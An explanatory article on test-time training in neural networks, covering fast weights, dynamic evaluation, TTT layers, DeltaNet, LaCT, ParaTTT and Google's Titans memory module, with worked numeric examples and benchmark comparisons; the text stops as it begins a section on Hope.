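# Test-time training and model weights that change during inference

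## What does it mean for a model's weights to change during inference?

Test-time training is a group of machine-learning methods that change some of a model's weights while the model is in use. The weights are the numbers in a neural network that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Usually, a developer trains a model once, freezes the weights and uses them for every user until the next version comes out. A model with test-time training takes further training steps on the input at hand, which might be a long document, a single puzzle or a batch of scored attempts at a problem. The idea dates back to small networks in the 1980s, and the name comes from work on image recognition in 2020, but the main focus is now language models.

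### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear functions in between. The weights are the multipliers, and a large language model has billions of them. The model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next.

Training finds useful values for the weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Researchers often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely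 tokens.

A gradient step changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Take a model with a single weight *w*, whose output is *w* times its input. Suppose *w* is 3, the input is 2 and the right answer is 10. The output is 6, and with squared error as the loss, the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, which in this case is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the loss. The step subtracts the gradient times a small number called the learning rate, say 0.05:

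*w* = 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8

The output is now 7.6 and the loss 5.76. A second step on the same example raises *w* to 4.28 and lowers the loss to about 2.07. Training a language model repeats this for all its weights at once, over a huge body of text. No human has to label that text, because the right answer is always the token that comes next. This is also true of text that a user pastes into a prompt, so a model can train on that too.

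Developers periodically save the weights to a file called a checkpoint. When a company or laboratory releases a model, it releases a checkpoint, which is also what outside evaluators usually test.

### What an ordinary model keeps while it runs

Inference means running a trained model to get an output. The weights do not change during ordinary inference, but the model still needs some record of the text so far. Most current language models are Transformers, a network design built around an operation called attention. For each token, an attention layer uses its fixed weights to compute three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and returns an average of their values in which closer matches count more. The keys and values are stored in a cache that grows with every token, so practical systems set a maximum length,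 called the context window, and discard whatever falls outside it (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*).

A model with frozen weights can therefore still behave quite differently from one prompt to the next. After seeing a few worked examples of a new task in the prompt, it can often do the task without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The "memories" that chat assistants keep about their users don't change the weights either. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, Claude stores this information in a separate database and looks it up when needed.

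There are good reasons to freeze a model's weights during inference. New training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Also, according to the same article, if every piece of user feedback changed a shared model, malicious users could easily train it to produce racist output.

### Learning steps during inference

Test-time training stores part of the record of the input in the weights. In the one-weight model above, the value 3.8 reflects the example (input 2, answer 10), and it stays at 3.8 if someone deletes the example. A long document can change millions of weights in the same way. Part of the appeal is that this can reduce computation on long texts. Attention has to scan the keys and values of all earlier tokens to produce each new one, so its work per token grows with the length of the text, as Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025)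 note in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. A set of weights stays the same size however long the text is, though this also means it cannot hold every detail.

*Fast weights* change during inference. Ordinary training sets the *slow weights*, which stay fixed during inference. An *update rule* is the fixed procedure that computes new fast weights from the old ones and the data just seen. It can be the gradient step shown above or something simpler. The rule may have adjustable settings, such as how strongly to write each new token into memory. In *GradLev* (Liu and Liu, 2026), those settings count as slow weights because they are learned in training and stay fixed in use.

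The learning steps on the input at hand form the *inner loop*. The *outer loop* is the ordinary training beforehand that prepares the starting weights and the update rule. In many recent methods, the outer loop includes practice runs of the inner loop. It treats a training text as though a user had just supplied it, runs the learning steps, measures the loss along the way and adjusts the starting weights so that the steps help more. For the one-weight model, this would mean taking a step on each of many small tasks from the same starting *w*, and shifting that starting value until the outputs after the step were as good as possible on average. Other methods apply gradient steps to a model that its developers never prepared for them.

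Sometimes the original weights do not change, and an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, alters the model's behaviour instead. Removing the adapter restores the original model. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation.

A *reset* returns the fast weights to their starting values. *ETT* (Zahirnia, Golpayegani and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example. It cuts a long document into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens, trains the model on those pieces for ten passes, answers the question about the document, and restores the original weights before the next input.

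In test-time training, the model's weights change, and the individual input defines what the model trains on. Two related ideas are easy to confuse with it. The first is spending more computation on a model whose weights stay fixed, for instance by sampling many answers and taking the most common. *TTRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning at test time, calls this test-time inference and treats it as a complement to test-time training. The second is continual learning as researchers have usually studied it, where a developer keeps updating one shared model as the world changes. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that its developer fine-tunes every hour on fresh news. At any given moment, that chatbot is the same for every user and every problem.

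### Where the idea comes from

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave every connection in a small network two weights, one slow and one fast, and used their sum. The fast weights learned quickly and then decayed towards zero, forming "a temporary overlay" on the slow weights. They taught a network 100 random pairs of ten-bit patterns, then five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. Retraining on some of the old pairs restored the rest almost as well as the retrained ones, even when the retraining covered only 10 of the 100. If the retraining is done in the fast weights, this repair is temporary, and the newer knowledge returns once they decay.

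Both kinds of weight in that network followed the same gradient, but at different speeds. As Irie and Gershman point out, nothing in the network learned how to write to the fast weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber added that ability in the early 1990s. His *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) describes a network that learns to produce weight changes for a second network. In present terms, the first network holds the slow weights, and training it is the outer loop.

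In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016), Ba, Hinton and colleagues returned to the subject and argued that networks lacked a memory that changes more slowly than the activity of their units, which changes at every step, but faster than their weights, which change only in training. In one test, a network read a string such as "c9k8j3f1" and then had to name the digit that followed "c". With 20 recurrent units, a network with fast weights got 1.81% of cases wrong, against 60.81% for an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time. With 100 units neither made any errors, so the benefit of fast weights was extra capacity in a small network.

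Language modelling arrived at a similar idea for a more practical reason. A word that has occurred once in a document is likely to occur again, and a model with fixed weights makes limited use of that. Dynamic evaluation addresses this by continuing to train the model during the test. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, credit the method to Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*. Krause and colleagues divide the test text into short segments, five tokens long for models that predict words. The model predicts each segment, then takes a gradient step on its loss for that segment before predicting the next. It never trains on a token before predicting it, so the score is fair. Each update also pulls the weights slightly back towards their original trained values, which makes older updates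 fade.

The gains were large for the time. A strong recurrent network's perplexity fell from 57.7 to 51.1 on Penn Treebank, a standard set of newspaper text, and from 66.1 to 44.3 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Krause and colleagues attributed the larger gain on WikiText-2 to regularities that run across neighbouring articles. That explanation requires the updates to last from one article to the next, so it already mattered when weight changes ended, though nobody then treated this as a safety issue. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) later applied the method to a Transformer.

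The name "test-time training" comes from a 2020 computer-vision method by Yu Sun and colleagues, which adapted an image classifier to each test image by training it on a side task that needed no label. Hardt and Sun (2023) used the name for large language models in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*. For each test text, their system retrieved similar texts, trained the model on them starting with the most similar, made its prediction, and then reset the weights. They considered letting the changes accumulate instead, but judged that this would make sense only if each test input resembled the one before it.

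### Four families and three questions

Current work on language models falls roughly into four families.

- **TTT layers** stand in for attention inside the network. Instead of a growing cache, the layer's memory of earlier tokens is a small model that trains as the tokens arrive.
- **Memory modules** are small networks inside a larger one that store what the model has read by updating their own weights, with learned control of what to keep. Google's Titans is the best-known example.
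- **Continued training on the context** descends from dynamic evaluation. The language model takes gradient steps on the text it is reading, with the ordinary next-token loss.
- **Fine-tuning for one task** builds a small training set, or a stream of rewards, out of a single problem and trains on that before giving an answer. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) did this for visual puzzles in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues for open problems in mathematics and engineering.

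The boundaries between these families are not sharp. Tandon and colleagues, for instance, count Titans as a variant of the TTT layer. For most purposes, a method's family matters less than the answers to three questions.

1. **Which weights change?** It may be the whole network, one block, an adapter, or a small matrix that exists only to be rewritten.
2. **What signal changes them?** If the signal is the loss on the input text, then whoever wrote the text has some influence over the weights. Rewards for the model's own attempts make the scoring rule the thing to examine.
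3. **When does the system reset them?** This settles whether one user's input can affect the answer to another's.

The answers vary even among the methods already mentioned:

| Method | Which weights change | Signal | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weights (Ba and colleagues) | A separate fast matrix | None from a loss; a fixed rule writes in recent activity | Starts at zero for each sequence |
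| Dynamic evaluation (Krause and colleagues) | The whole network | Next-token loss on the segment just read | None between articles; a steady pull towards the trained values |
| ETT (Zahirnia and colleagues) | The whole network, or selected layers | Next-token loss on the document | After each answer |
| Puzzle fine-tuning (Akyürek and colleagues) | An adapter | Loss on the puzzle's worked examples | A separate adapter for each task |
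| GradLev (Liu and Liu) | The final feed-forward block | Next-token loss after every token | At document and context boundaries |

### One name for two things

"Test-time training" can mean either a kind of network layer or ordinary fine-tuning done at inference. An introductory note by NVIDIA first defines the term broadly, as any method that keeps updating parameters during inference, and then gives the newer meaning, an architecture that serves as an alternative to attention. Akyürek and colleagues note in a footnote that their use of the term is "related but distinct" from the layer sense.

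A TTT layer is part of the model's design, so its developer has to train the network with the layer in place, and the updates then happen on every input. An operator can instead fine-tune an existing model at inference, as Akyürek and colleagues did with Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta that has no TTT layer. A description of a model's architecture would include a TTT layer, but not whether an operator was fine-tuning the model between a user's question and the answer.

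## How does a test-time training layer work?

The TTT layer, which stands in for attention, is an attempt to get around a trade-off between two older kinds of layer.

### Two ways to remember a text

Attention can look up any earlier detail because it keeps every token's key and value. But the computation for a whole text grows with the square of its length, so doubling the length quadruples the computation.

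A recurrent layer keeps a *state*, a fixed-size block of numbers. It updates the state after each token and then discards the token, so the millionth token takes no more compute than the tenth. But everything the model may need later has to fit in that block.

In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this drawback on books. Later tokens should be easier to predict on average, because the model has more context to use. A Transformer's perplexity kept falling across 32,000 tokens of context, while the perplexity of Mamba, a popular recurrent design, stopped falling after about 16,000.

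Ordinary training is already a good way to compress text, since a large language model's weights hold much of what was in an enormous training set. A test-time training layer builds on this observation. Its state is the weights of a small model, and each update to that state is a training step, with the text so far as the training set.

### One token, step by step

Call the small model *f* and its weights *W*. These are the fast weights. When a token arrives, as a list of numbers *x*, the layer does four things:

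1. It multiplies *x* by three matrices to get a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*, as an attention layer would.
2. It runs *f* on the key and measures how far the result is from the value. The loss is ‖*f*(*k*; *W*) − *v*‖², the sum of the squared differences.
3. It takes one gradient step on *W* to reduce that loss, and changes nothing else.
4. It runs the updated model on the query. The result, *f*(*q*; *W*), is the layer's output, which passes to the rest of the network.

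The small model therefore learns to return *v* when it receives *k*. A later token whose query resembles *k* will get back something like *v*. The inner loss is calculated only from lists of numbers inside the network and does not involve the next word.

The outer loop trains the three matrices, the starting weights *W*₀, a rule that sets the step size for each token, and the rest of the network, all on the usual next-token loss. A gradient step is just arithmetic, so the outer loop can calculate how a small change to one of the matrices would alter the inner steps and, through them, the final prediction. Over many training texts, it learns to produce keys and values worth storing, without a human specifying what the layer should remember. After training, everything the outer loop trained stays fixed and only *W* changes, starting from *W*₀ for each new sequence.

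Sun and colleagues tried two versions of *f*. In TTT-Linear it is a single matrix, and in TTT-MLP it is a two-layer network.

### A memory with two entries

A small example shows what such a memory can and can't do. Let *W* be a 2×2 matrix that starts at zero, and let the output for a key be *Wk*. Use the loss ½‖*Wk* − *v*‖² and a step size of 1. The update is then

*W* ← *W* − (*Wk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ

The product of a list *a* with *k*ᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th number of *a* times the *j*-th number of *k*.

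The first pair to be stored is *k*₁ = (1, 0) and *v*₁ = (2, 1). The memory is empty, so its prediction is (0, 0) and the update writes the pair in. *W* now has rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and multiplying *W* by *k*₁ gives *v*₁.

Next, the layer stores *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with *v*₂ = (0, 1). Because *k*₂ points partly in the same direction as *k*₁, the memory already returns (1.2, 0.6) for it. The error is (1.2, −0.4). After the update, *W* has rows (1.28, −0.96) and (1.24, 0.32). Now *k*₂ returns exactly (0, 1), but *k*₁ returns (1.28, 1.24) instead of (2, 1).

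Writing one pair changes what the memory returns for every key that overlaps with that pair's key, an effect called interference. The overlap here is the dot product of the two keys, 0.6. Had *k*₂ been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the memory would have kept both pairs intact. But two dimensions allow only two mutually perpendicular keys, and *d* dimensions allow only *d*. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that a text with more than *d* tokens exceeds the memory's capacity, so a good update rule has to select what to overwrite.

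The matrix in the two-pair example has enough capacity, though. With rows (2, −1.5) and (1, 0.5), it stores both pairs perfectly, and training on the two pairs alternately for long enough would produce those values. But the layer takes only one step per token, which favours the most recent input.

Compare this with *linear attention*, an older and simpler design. Ordinary attention turns the matches between query and keys into the weights of an average. Linear attention uses the raw matches, and the whole cache then collapses into one matrix, a running sum of *vk*ᵀ. Each update adds the new pair without subtracting what the memory already returned:

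| Update rule | Recall of *k*₁, correct answer (2, 1) | Recall of *k*₂, correct answer (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the prediction, then write | (1.28, 1.24) | (0, 1) |
| Linear attention: only write | (2, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |

Linear attention gets both wrong. For *k*₂, it returns the correct value plus (1.2, 0.6) left over from the earlier pair. If the same pair arrived twice, linear attention would return double the value.

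The rule that subtracts the prediction is the *delta rule*, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Schlag and colleagues built it into a language-model layer, now called DeltaNet, with a learned "write strength" between 0 and 1. A strength of 1 replaces the old value entirely, and 0 leaves the memory unchanged. In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the updates in DeltaNet and linear attention as gradient steps on different losses. DeltaNet uses ½‖*Wk* − *v*‖², so the correction grows with the error. Linear attention uses the negative dot product of *Wk* and *v*, so its step is the same size even when the memory already has the right answer.

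DeltaNet was a TTT layer before the term existed. It is TTT-Linear with one token per update and without the normalisation and shortcut connection that stabilise TTT-Linear. Sun and colleagues added a recipe that works for any small model, including the MLP in TTT-MLP. However, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that layers of this kind amount to a learned form of linear attention.

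### More steps, better predictions

Sun and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters (weights). With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear, Mamba and a Transformer did about equally well for the same amount of computation. Both TTT layers did better than Mamba at 8,000 tokens and at 32,000 tokens of book text. TTT-MLP did better than TTT-Linear on long contexts but worse on short ones, where its extra capacity did not help.

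"Learning to (Learn at Test Time): RNNs with Expressive Hidden States" starts from linear attention and adds the parts of TTT-Linear one at a time, using a 125-million-parameter model and texts of 2,048 tokens. Perplexity fell from 15.23 to 11.09 overall. The largest single drop, from 14.05 to 12.35, came from taking more gradient steps. Before that change, the layer computed the gradients for all 2,048 tokens at the starting weights *W*₀. Afterwards, it processed the tokens in batches of 16 and computed each batch's gradients at the weights left by the previous batch.

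If the layer computes both gradients for the two-entry memory while *W* is still zero and then applies them together, the correction for *k*₂ can't account for *v*₁, because *v*₁ isn't in the memory yet. The result is exactly the linear-attention row of the table. Sun and colleagues proved that this equivalence with linear attention holds in general for a linear memory that starts at zero, given a suitable step size. Gradients in a large batch are *stale*, meaning that they correct the mistakes of an old memory rather than the current one.

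### Why small steps waste a graphics chip

Batches smaller than 16 lowered perplexity further, so the layer should update after every token if only quality matters. Sun and colleagues stopped at 16 for speed. Each gradient depends on the weights left by the previous token, so updating after every token means processing tokens one at a time. Memory traffic also slows small batches. A modern graphics chip (GPU) can do hundreds of arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so a program that fetches a lot and calculates little leaves most of the chip idle.

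Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, put numbers on this. Multiplying an *h*×*h* matrix of fast weights by a batch of *b* tokens gives at best

*b* / (1 + 2*b*/*h*)

operations per byte moved. An NVIDIA H100 needs about 290 to run at full speed. With *h* = 1,024, a single token gives about 1 and a batch of 16 gives 15.5, but a batch of 2,048 gives about 410. In practice, TTT layers with small batches often ran at less than 5% of the chip's peak.

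Zhang and colleagues therefore used much larger chunks. Their method, LaCT, updates the fast weights once per chunk of 2,048 to one million tokens, and reached up to 70% of peak throughput on NVIDIA's A100. That efficiency let them use a much larger memory. The fast weights made up 40% of the model in their largest configuration, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier methods.

The drawback is that the layer loses the order of the tokens within a chunk, because it adds up all their gradients. For text, it also has to compute each token's output from the weights at the start of the chunk, since the weights at the end already contain information from later tokens. Through this memory alone, a word could not use information from a previous sentence in the same chunk. LaCT therefore adds *sliding-window attention*, which is ordinary attention over only the most recent few thousand tokens.

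On text, with 3 billion parameters and sequences of 32,000 tokens, LaCT trained at 4,300 to 5,000 tokens per second depending on its optimiser, compared with 5,100 for DeltaNet with the same window attention and 4,100 for a full Transformer. LaCT also predicted tokens late in the text better than DeltaNet did, and was better at retrieving details. However, when Zhang and colleagues gave it a linear memory no larger than that of gated linear attention, a version of linear attention that can forget, LaCT did worse. It overtook the token-by-token methods only with a larger, nonlinear memory and Muon, an optimiser that evens out an update across its different directions. Large chunks therefore make poorer use of a given amount of memory on text, and LaCT outperforms the token-by-token methods because it has more memory.

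Later work tries to recover some of what chunking loses. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) still computes gradients at the start of the chunk, but gives each token its own step size, momentum and decay. It then uses a formula to directly compute the weights that applying those settings one token at a time would have produced. The resulting model stayed above 90% accuracy at finding a passkey hidden in text eight times its training length. *TNT* (Li and colleagues, 2026) instead pretrains with large chunks for speed, then fine-tunes with small ones for accuracy. Training ran up to 17 times faster than with the most accurate baseline setup, and the models also improved.

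### Exact updates in parallel

A linear memory doesn't need this compromise. Yang and colleagues showed that DeltaNet's matrix is always a sum of terms *uk*ᵀ, where *u* is the correction the layer wrote for that token. In the example, *u*₁ = (2, 1), and the second correction follows from the overlap of the keys:

*u*₂ = *v*₂ − 0.6 × *u*₁ = (0, 1) − (1.2, 0.6) = (−1.2, 0.4)

None of this requires *W* itself, so a GPU can compute the overlaps between all the keys in a chunk with one large matrix multiplication, use them to work out the corrections, and update *W* once at the end. The result is the same as updating *W* after every token. This method made it practical to train a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet on 100 billion tokens, and the model outperformed Mamba.

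The shortcut fails for a memory with more than one layer, because its gradients depend on the current weights in a more complicated way. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, October 2026) offers a way around this. If the gradient at every token were known in advance, the weights would be simple running sums, which GPUs compute quickly. ParaTTT therefore starts by guessing that the gradients in the hidden layers are zero. It uses this guess to compute the weights at every token, runs the memory forward, and handles the last layer exactly with the parallel method for the delta rule. It then passes the errors back through the hidden layers to get a better guess, and repeats. The true gradients are the ones this procedure leaves unchanged. Reaching them for certain could take as many rounds as there are tokens, but Loo and colleagues normally use two.

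On 4,096 tokens, two rounds were as accurate as updating in blocks of about five tokens, and the memory update alone was 32 times faster. A whole model of 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times faster than one with TTT-MLP. But a ParaTTT layer still took 4.7 times as long as a layer of Gated DeltaNet, a linear memory that adds learned forgetting to the delta rule.

Loo and colleagues also trained four kinds of model at 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens:

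| Model | Perplexity on WikiText-103 (lower is better) | Recall of facts from web pages, SWDE (%) | Finding planted items in 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 15.04 | 75.3 | 78.1 |
| ParaTTT | 15.21 | 62.8 | 53.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 15.42 | 56.7 | 33.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 15.78 | 59.0 | 50.8 |

The deep memory beat both linear ones on all three measures. Each result comes from a single training run, and ParaTTT used more computation, so the smaller gaps don't mean much. The Transformer's lead on the two lookup tests is much larger. A fixed-size memory can come close to attention at predicting ordinary text and still be far worse at finding one particular detail.

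ParaTTT processes a prompt with the two-round approximation but applies the exact update to each token it generates. The same text can therefore produce slightly different fast weights depending on whether it was in the prompt or generated by the model, which matters when trying to reproduce a model's behaviour. On 512-token texts, the two calculations agreed closely after a few rounds. On longer documents, Loo and colleagues found a larger gap, which extra rounds only partly closed.

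### Images and one-minute cartoons

Large chunks are an awkward fit for text because word order matters so much. Zhang and colleagues tested LaCT on sets of photographs of one object, which have no natural order, and had it render the object from a new angle. With a linear memory of equal size, LaCT beat Mamba-2 on this task, though it had lost to Mamba-2 on text. The full version of LaCT took 1.4 seconds to process 48 images (about 196,000 tokens), while full attention took 16.1 seconds and produced pictures of similar quality.

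*Vision-TTT* (Kong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applied the layer to single images. It went back to batches of 16 and ran the layer over the pieces of each image in forward and reverse order. Its smallest model classified 77.7% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 72.2% for a vision Transformer of similar size. On images of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels, it ran 4.7 times faster than the Transformer and used 89% less memory.

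The most ambitious use of TTT layers outside text so far is probably the video experiment in *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (Dalal, Koceja and colleagues, 2025). A one-minute video has more than 300,000 tokens, and full attention would have made generation 11 times slower than attention within short segments. Dalal and colleagues added TTT-MLP layers to CogVideo-X, a model with 5 billion parameters that could produce three-second clips. They limited attention to each three-second segment, while the TTT layers ran across the whole video in both directions and updated their weights every 64 tokens. A learned gate kept the new layers' influence small at first, so that they didn't degrade the model's existing abilities before they were trained.

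The training data consisted of 81 *Tom and Jerry* episodes from the 1940s, about seven hours of video. Human annotators wrote a paragraph describing each three-second segment. Fine-tuning began with three-second clips and moved up in stages to 63-second clips, taking the equivalent of 50 hours on 256 H100 chips.

To evaluate the result, the team compared TTT-MLP with other methods that used the same base model and fine-tuning but a different layer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 100 new plots, and the team generated one video per plot with each method. Human judges then compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had made them, judging each pair on one of four qualities: following the text, natural motion, appearance, or consistency over time. On the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players, TTT-MLP averaged 1033, sliding-window attention 999, Gated DeltaNet 991 and Mamba 2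 978.

A lead of 34 Elo points means winning about 55% of comparisons, a real but modest advantage. It was largest for motion and for consistency over time, where a better long-range memory ought to help, and there was no advantage in following the text. The result also depended on the length of the video. In a preliminary round with 18-second videos, about 100,000 tokens each, Gated DeltaNet was 28 points ahead of TTT-MLP. TTT-MLP also took 1.4 times as long as Gated DeltaNet to generate a video and 2.1 times as long to train. The one-minute cartoons still had visible faults with every method. In some of the TTT-MLP videos, boxes changed shape between segments and a piece of cheese hung in mid-air, which Dalal and colleagues attributed to the limits of the original 5-billion-parameter model.

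## How do learned memory modules decide what to keep?

A basic TTT layer controls what it stores only through the size of its update for each token. It can remove old content only by overwriting it. Google's Titans adds two more controls, one that carries each update over into the tokens that follow and another that lets old content decay. Hope, a later Google design, also has parts that change at different speeds.

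### Surprise, momentum and forgetting

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) introduced a memory module that is a small network, usually with two or more layers. As in a TTT layer, every token supplies a key and a value, and the loss ℓ is the squared distance between the value and what the memory returns for the key. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this loss "surprise", by analogy with people, who remember unexpected events better than routine ones.

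The gradient measures surprise relative to the memory's current contents, not how improbable the next word is. A rare word produces a small gradient if the memory already returns roughly the right value for its key.

With *W* for the memory's weights and *x* for the token, the update is

*S*ₜ = *η*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*ₜ∇ℓ(*W*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

*W*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ)*W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

*S* is the change written to memory. Its first term is momentum, a fraction *η* of the previous change, and its second is the ordinary gradient step for the new token, with step size *θ*. The forgetting gate *α* sets how much the existing memory shrinks, from 0, which keeps all of it, to 1, which erases it.

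The layer uses slow weights to compute new values of *η*, *θ* and *α* for each token. The outer loop trains those weights on the usual next-token loss, so the layer learns to keep information that tended to improve later predictions in training.

Take a memory with a single weight that starts at zero, and fix the settings at *θ* = 0.25, *η* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.2. The first token has key 1 and value 4. The memory returns 0, so the gradient is 2 × (0 − 4) × 1 = −8. The change is 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the weight becomes 2. The next four tokens have key 0, which stands in for text on an unrelated subject. Their gradients are zero, so only momentum and forgetting act:

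| Token | Gradient | Change *S* | Weight *W* | *W* without momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (surprising) | −8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (unrelated) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 × 2 + 1 = 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 (unrelated) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.5 = 2.58 | 1.28 |
| 4 (unrelated) | 0 | 0.25 | 2.31 | 1.02 |
| 5 (unrelated) | 0 | 0.125 | 1.98 | 0.82 |

The memory of the first token peaks one token later and then fades. If the same key and value arrived again as token 6, the gradient would be about −4, half what it was the first time.

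A constant *α* of 0.2 would erase stored information far too quickly for real text. At 0.001, a write would take about 690 tokens to lose half its strength. Because *α* varies from token to token, a trained layer could hold its contents almost unchanged through a long passage, then clear most of them when the subject changes.

Google's summary for a general audience, *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), is less precise than the equations in three places. One is its description of momentum as a way to capture relevant tokens that follow a surprising one, even when they aren't surprising themselves. In the equations, momentum carries forward the earlier write. In the table, tokens 2 to 5 add nothing of their own, and the memory keeps storing token 1.

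The summary also describes the memory as updating only on the most novel information, but the equations have no threshold, so every token with a nonzero gradient writes something. Its example is a picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report, which the model would prioritise for "permanent storage". Nothing in the module is permanent in the usual sense. Content decays whenever *α* is above zero, and *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) groups Titans with other memories whose fast weights are specific to a single sequence.

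### Three ways to join the memory to attention

The memory can work alone, but the main Titans models combine it with attention over a limited stretch of text. Behrouz and colleagues tried three arrangements.

In *memory as a context*, the model splits the text into segments. It queries the memory with the current segment, places the retrieved material in front of that segment, and runs attention over both. The output of attention then updates the memory, so attention filters what gets stored as well as controlling how much of the retrieved material is used.

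*Memory as a gate* runs sliding-window attention in parallel with the memory, which reads the input directly, and combines their outputs with a gate.

*Memory as a layer* puts the memory layer before attention, so attention receives only what the memory layer passes on. Most earlier models that mixed recurrent layers with attention used this design.

All three also have a component confusingly named *persistent memory*, a set of learned vectors that the model places at the start of every sequence. These vectors are the same for every input and stay fixed during inference, so they are slow weights. Behrouz and colleagues intend them to hold general knowledge about the task.

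### What the Titans experiments found

The largest Titans models had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. The accuracy column below shows the average of eight tests of language understanding and common sense.

| Model (760 million parameters) | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 25.21 | 48.6 |
| TTT layers | 24.17 | 49.4 |
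| Gated DeltaNet | 21.18 | 49.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 19.88 | 51.4 |
| Titans memory alone | 20.04 | 51.5 |
| Titans, memory as a context | 19.93 | 52.5 |
| Titans, memory as a gate | 18.61 | 52.5 |
| Titans, memory as a layer | 19.07 | 50.9 |

(The paper prints 47.3 as the average for TTT layers, but the eight scores in its own table average 49.4.)

The gaps were much larger when the model had to find one planted item in a long text. In the hardest version, with 16,000 tokens, TTT layers, Mamba-2 and DeltaNet all scored zero. The Titans memory alone found 80.6% of the items, and the Titans variant that uses memory as a context found 95.2%.

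Removing parts of the module one at a time gives some idea of what each contributes. A smaller model with the full memory module had a perplexity of 27.01. This rose to 29.04 without forgetting, 28.98 without momentum and 28.49 with a one-layer linear memory. Accuracy on a long-context test fell from 92.7% to between 85% and 87% in each case. Forgetting and momentum therefore mattered about equally, and each affected perplexity slightly more than the memory's depth did.

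Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents, and that Titans works with inputs of more than two million tokens. In the longest comparisons, they had fine-tuned Titans on the task but not GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence about how the two models compare in general. It is still good evidence that the memory can hold facts over long distances.

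### Independent tests of Titans

Google did not release code with the Titans paper. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model from the paper's description and found several important details missing, including the number of attention layers and whether predictions came from every segment or only the last.

The results were mixed. The memory clearly helped a model that had to read its input in short pieces, raising its ranking score on a film-recommendation task from 0.34 to 0.44. But BERT4Rec, an ordinary attention model that saw the whole history at once, scored 0.45. On filling in missing words in news articles, Titans and a standard baseline scored nearly the same. These were small models reading at most 512 tokens, so the tests provide little evidence for or against Titans' main claim, which concerns very long texts.

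In another experiment, Di Nepi and colleagues trained a model on 30% of a news dataset, froze everything except the memory, and let the memory keep updating. After 50 passes, scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further passes they slowly got worse. One explanation they suggest is that the frozen matrices kept producing the same keys and values while the memory drifted away from them. Titans was built to store the details of one sequence, and this result suggests that running the same updates for longer doesn't turn those details into general skill.

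Other groups have tried the module outside language. *On Memory* (2025) compared memory designs for world models, which predict how a scene will change. Titans had lower errors than the baseline in the model's internal representation but did worse on most measures of image quality. One likely reason is that training through the inner loop requires gradients of gradients, which developers usually cut short to save computation, and this biases the outer loop. *Decision Titan* (2026) had more success with an agent that learned from recorded behaviour and had to retain an instruction through a long wait in a maze. It also compared versions with and without momentum, but averaged only two to five runs for each, too few to show how much momentum adds.

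### Hope: one network, several speeds

In a Titans model, the memory changes as the text arrives, and everything else stays fixed after training. In *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), the Google group argues that this two-speed split is arbitrary and that a network could have many parts updating at many rates.

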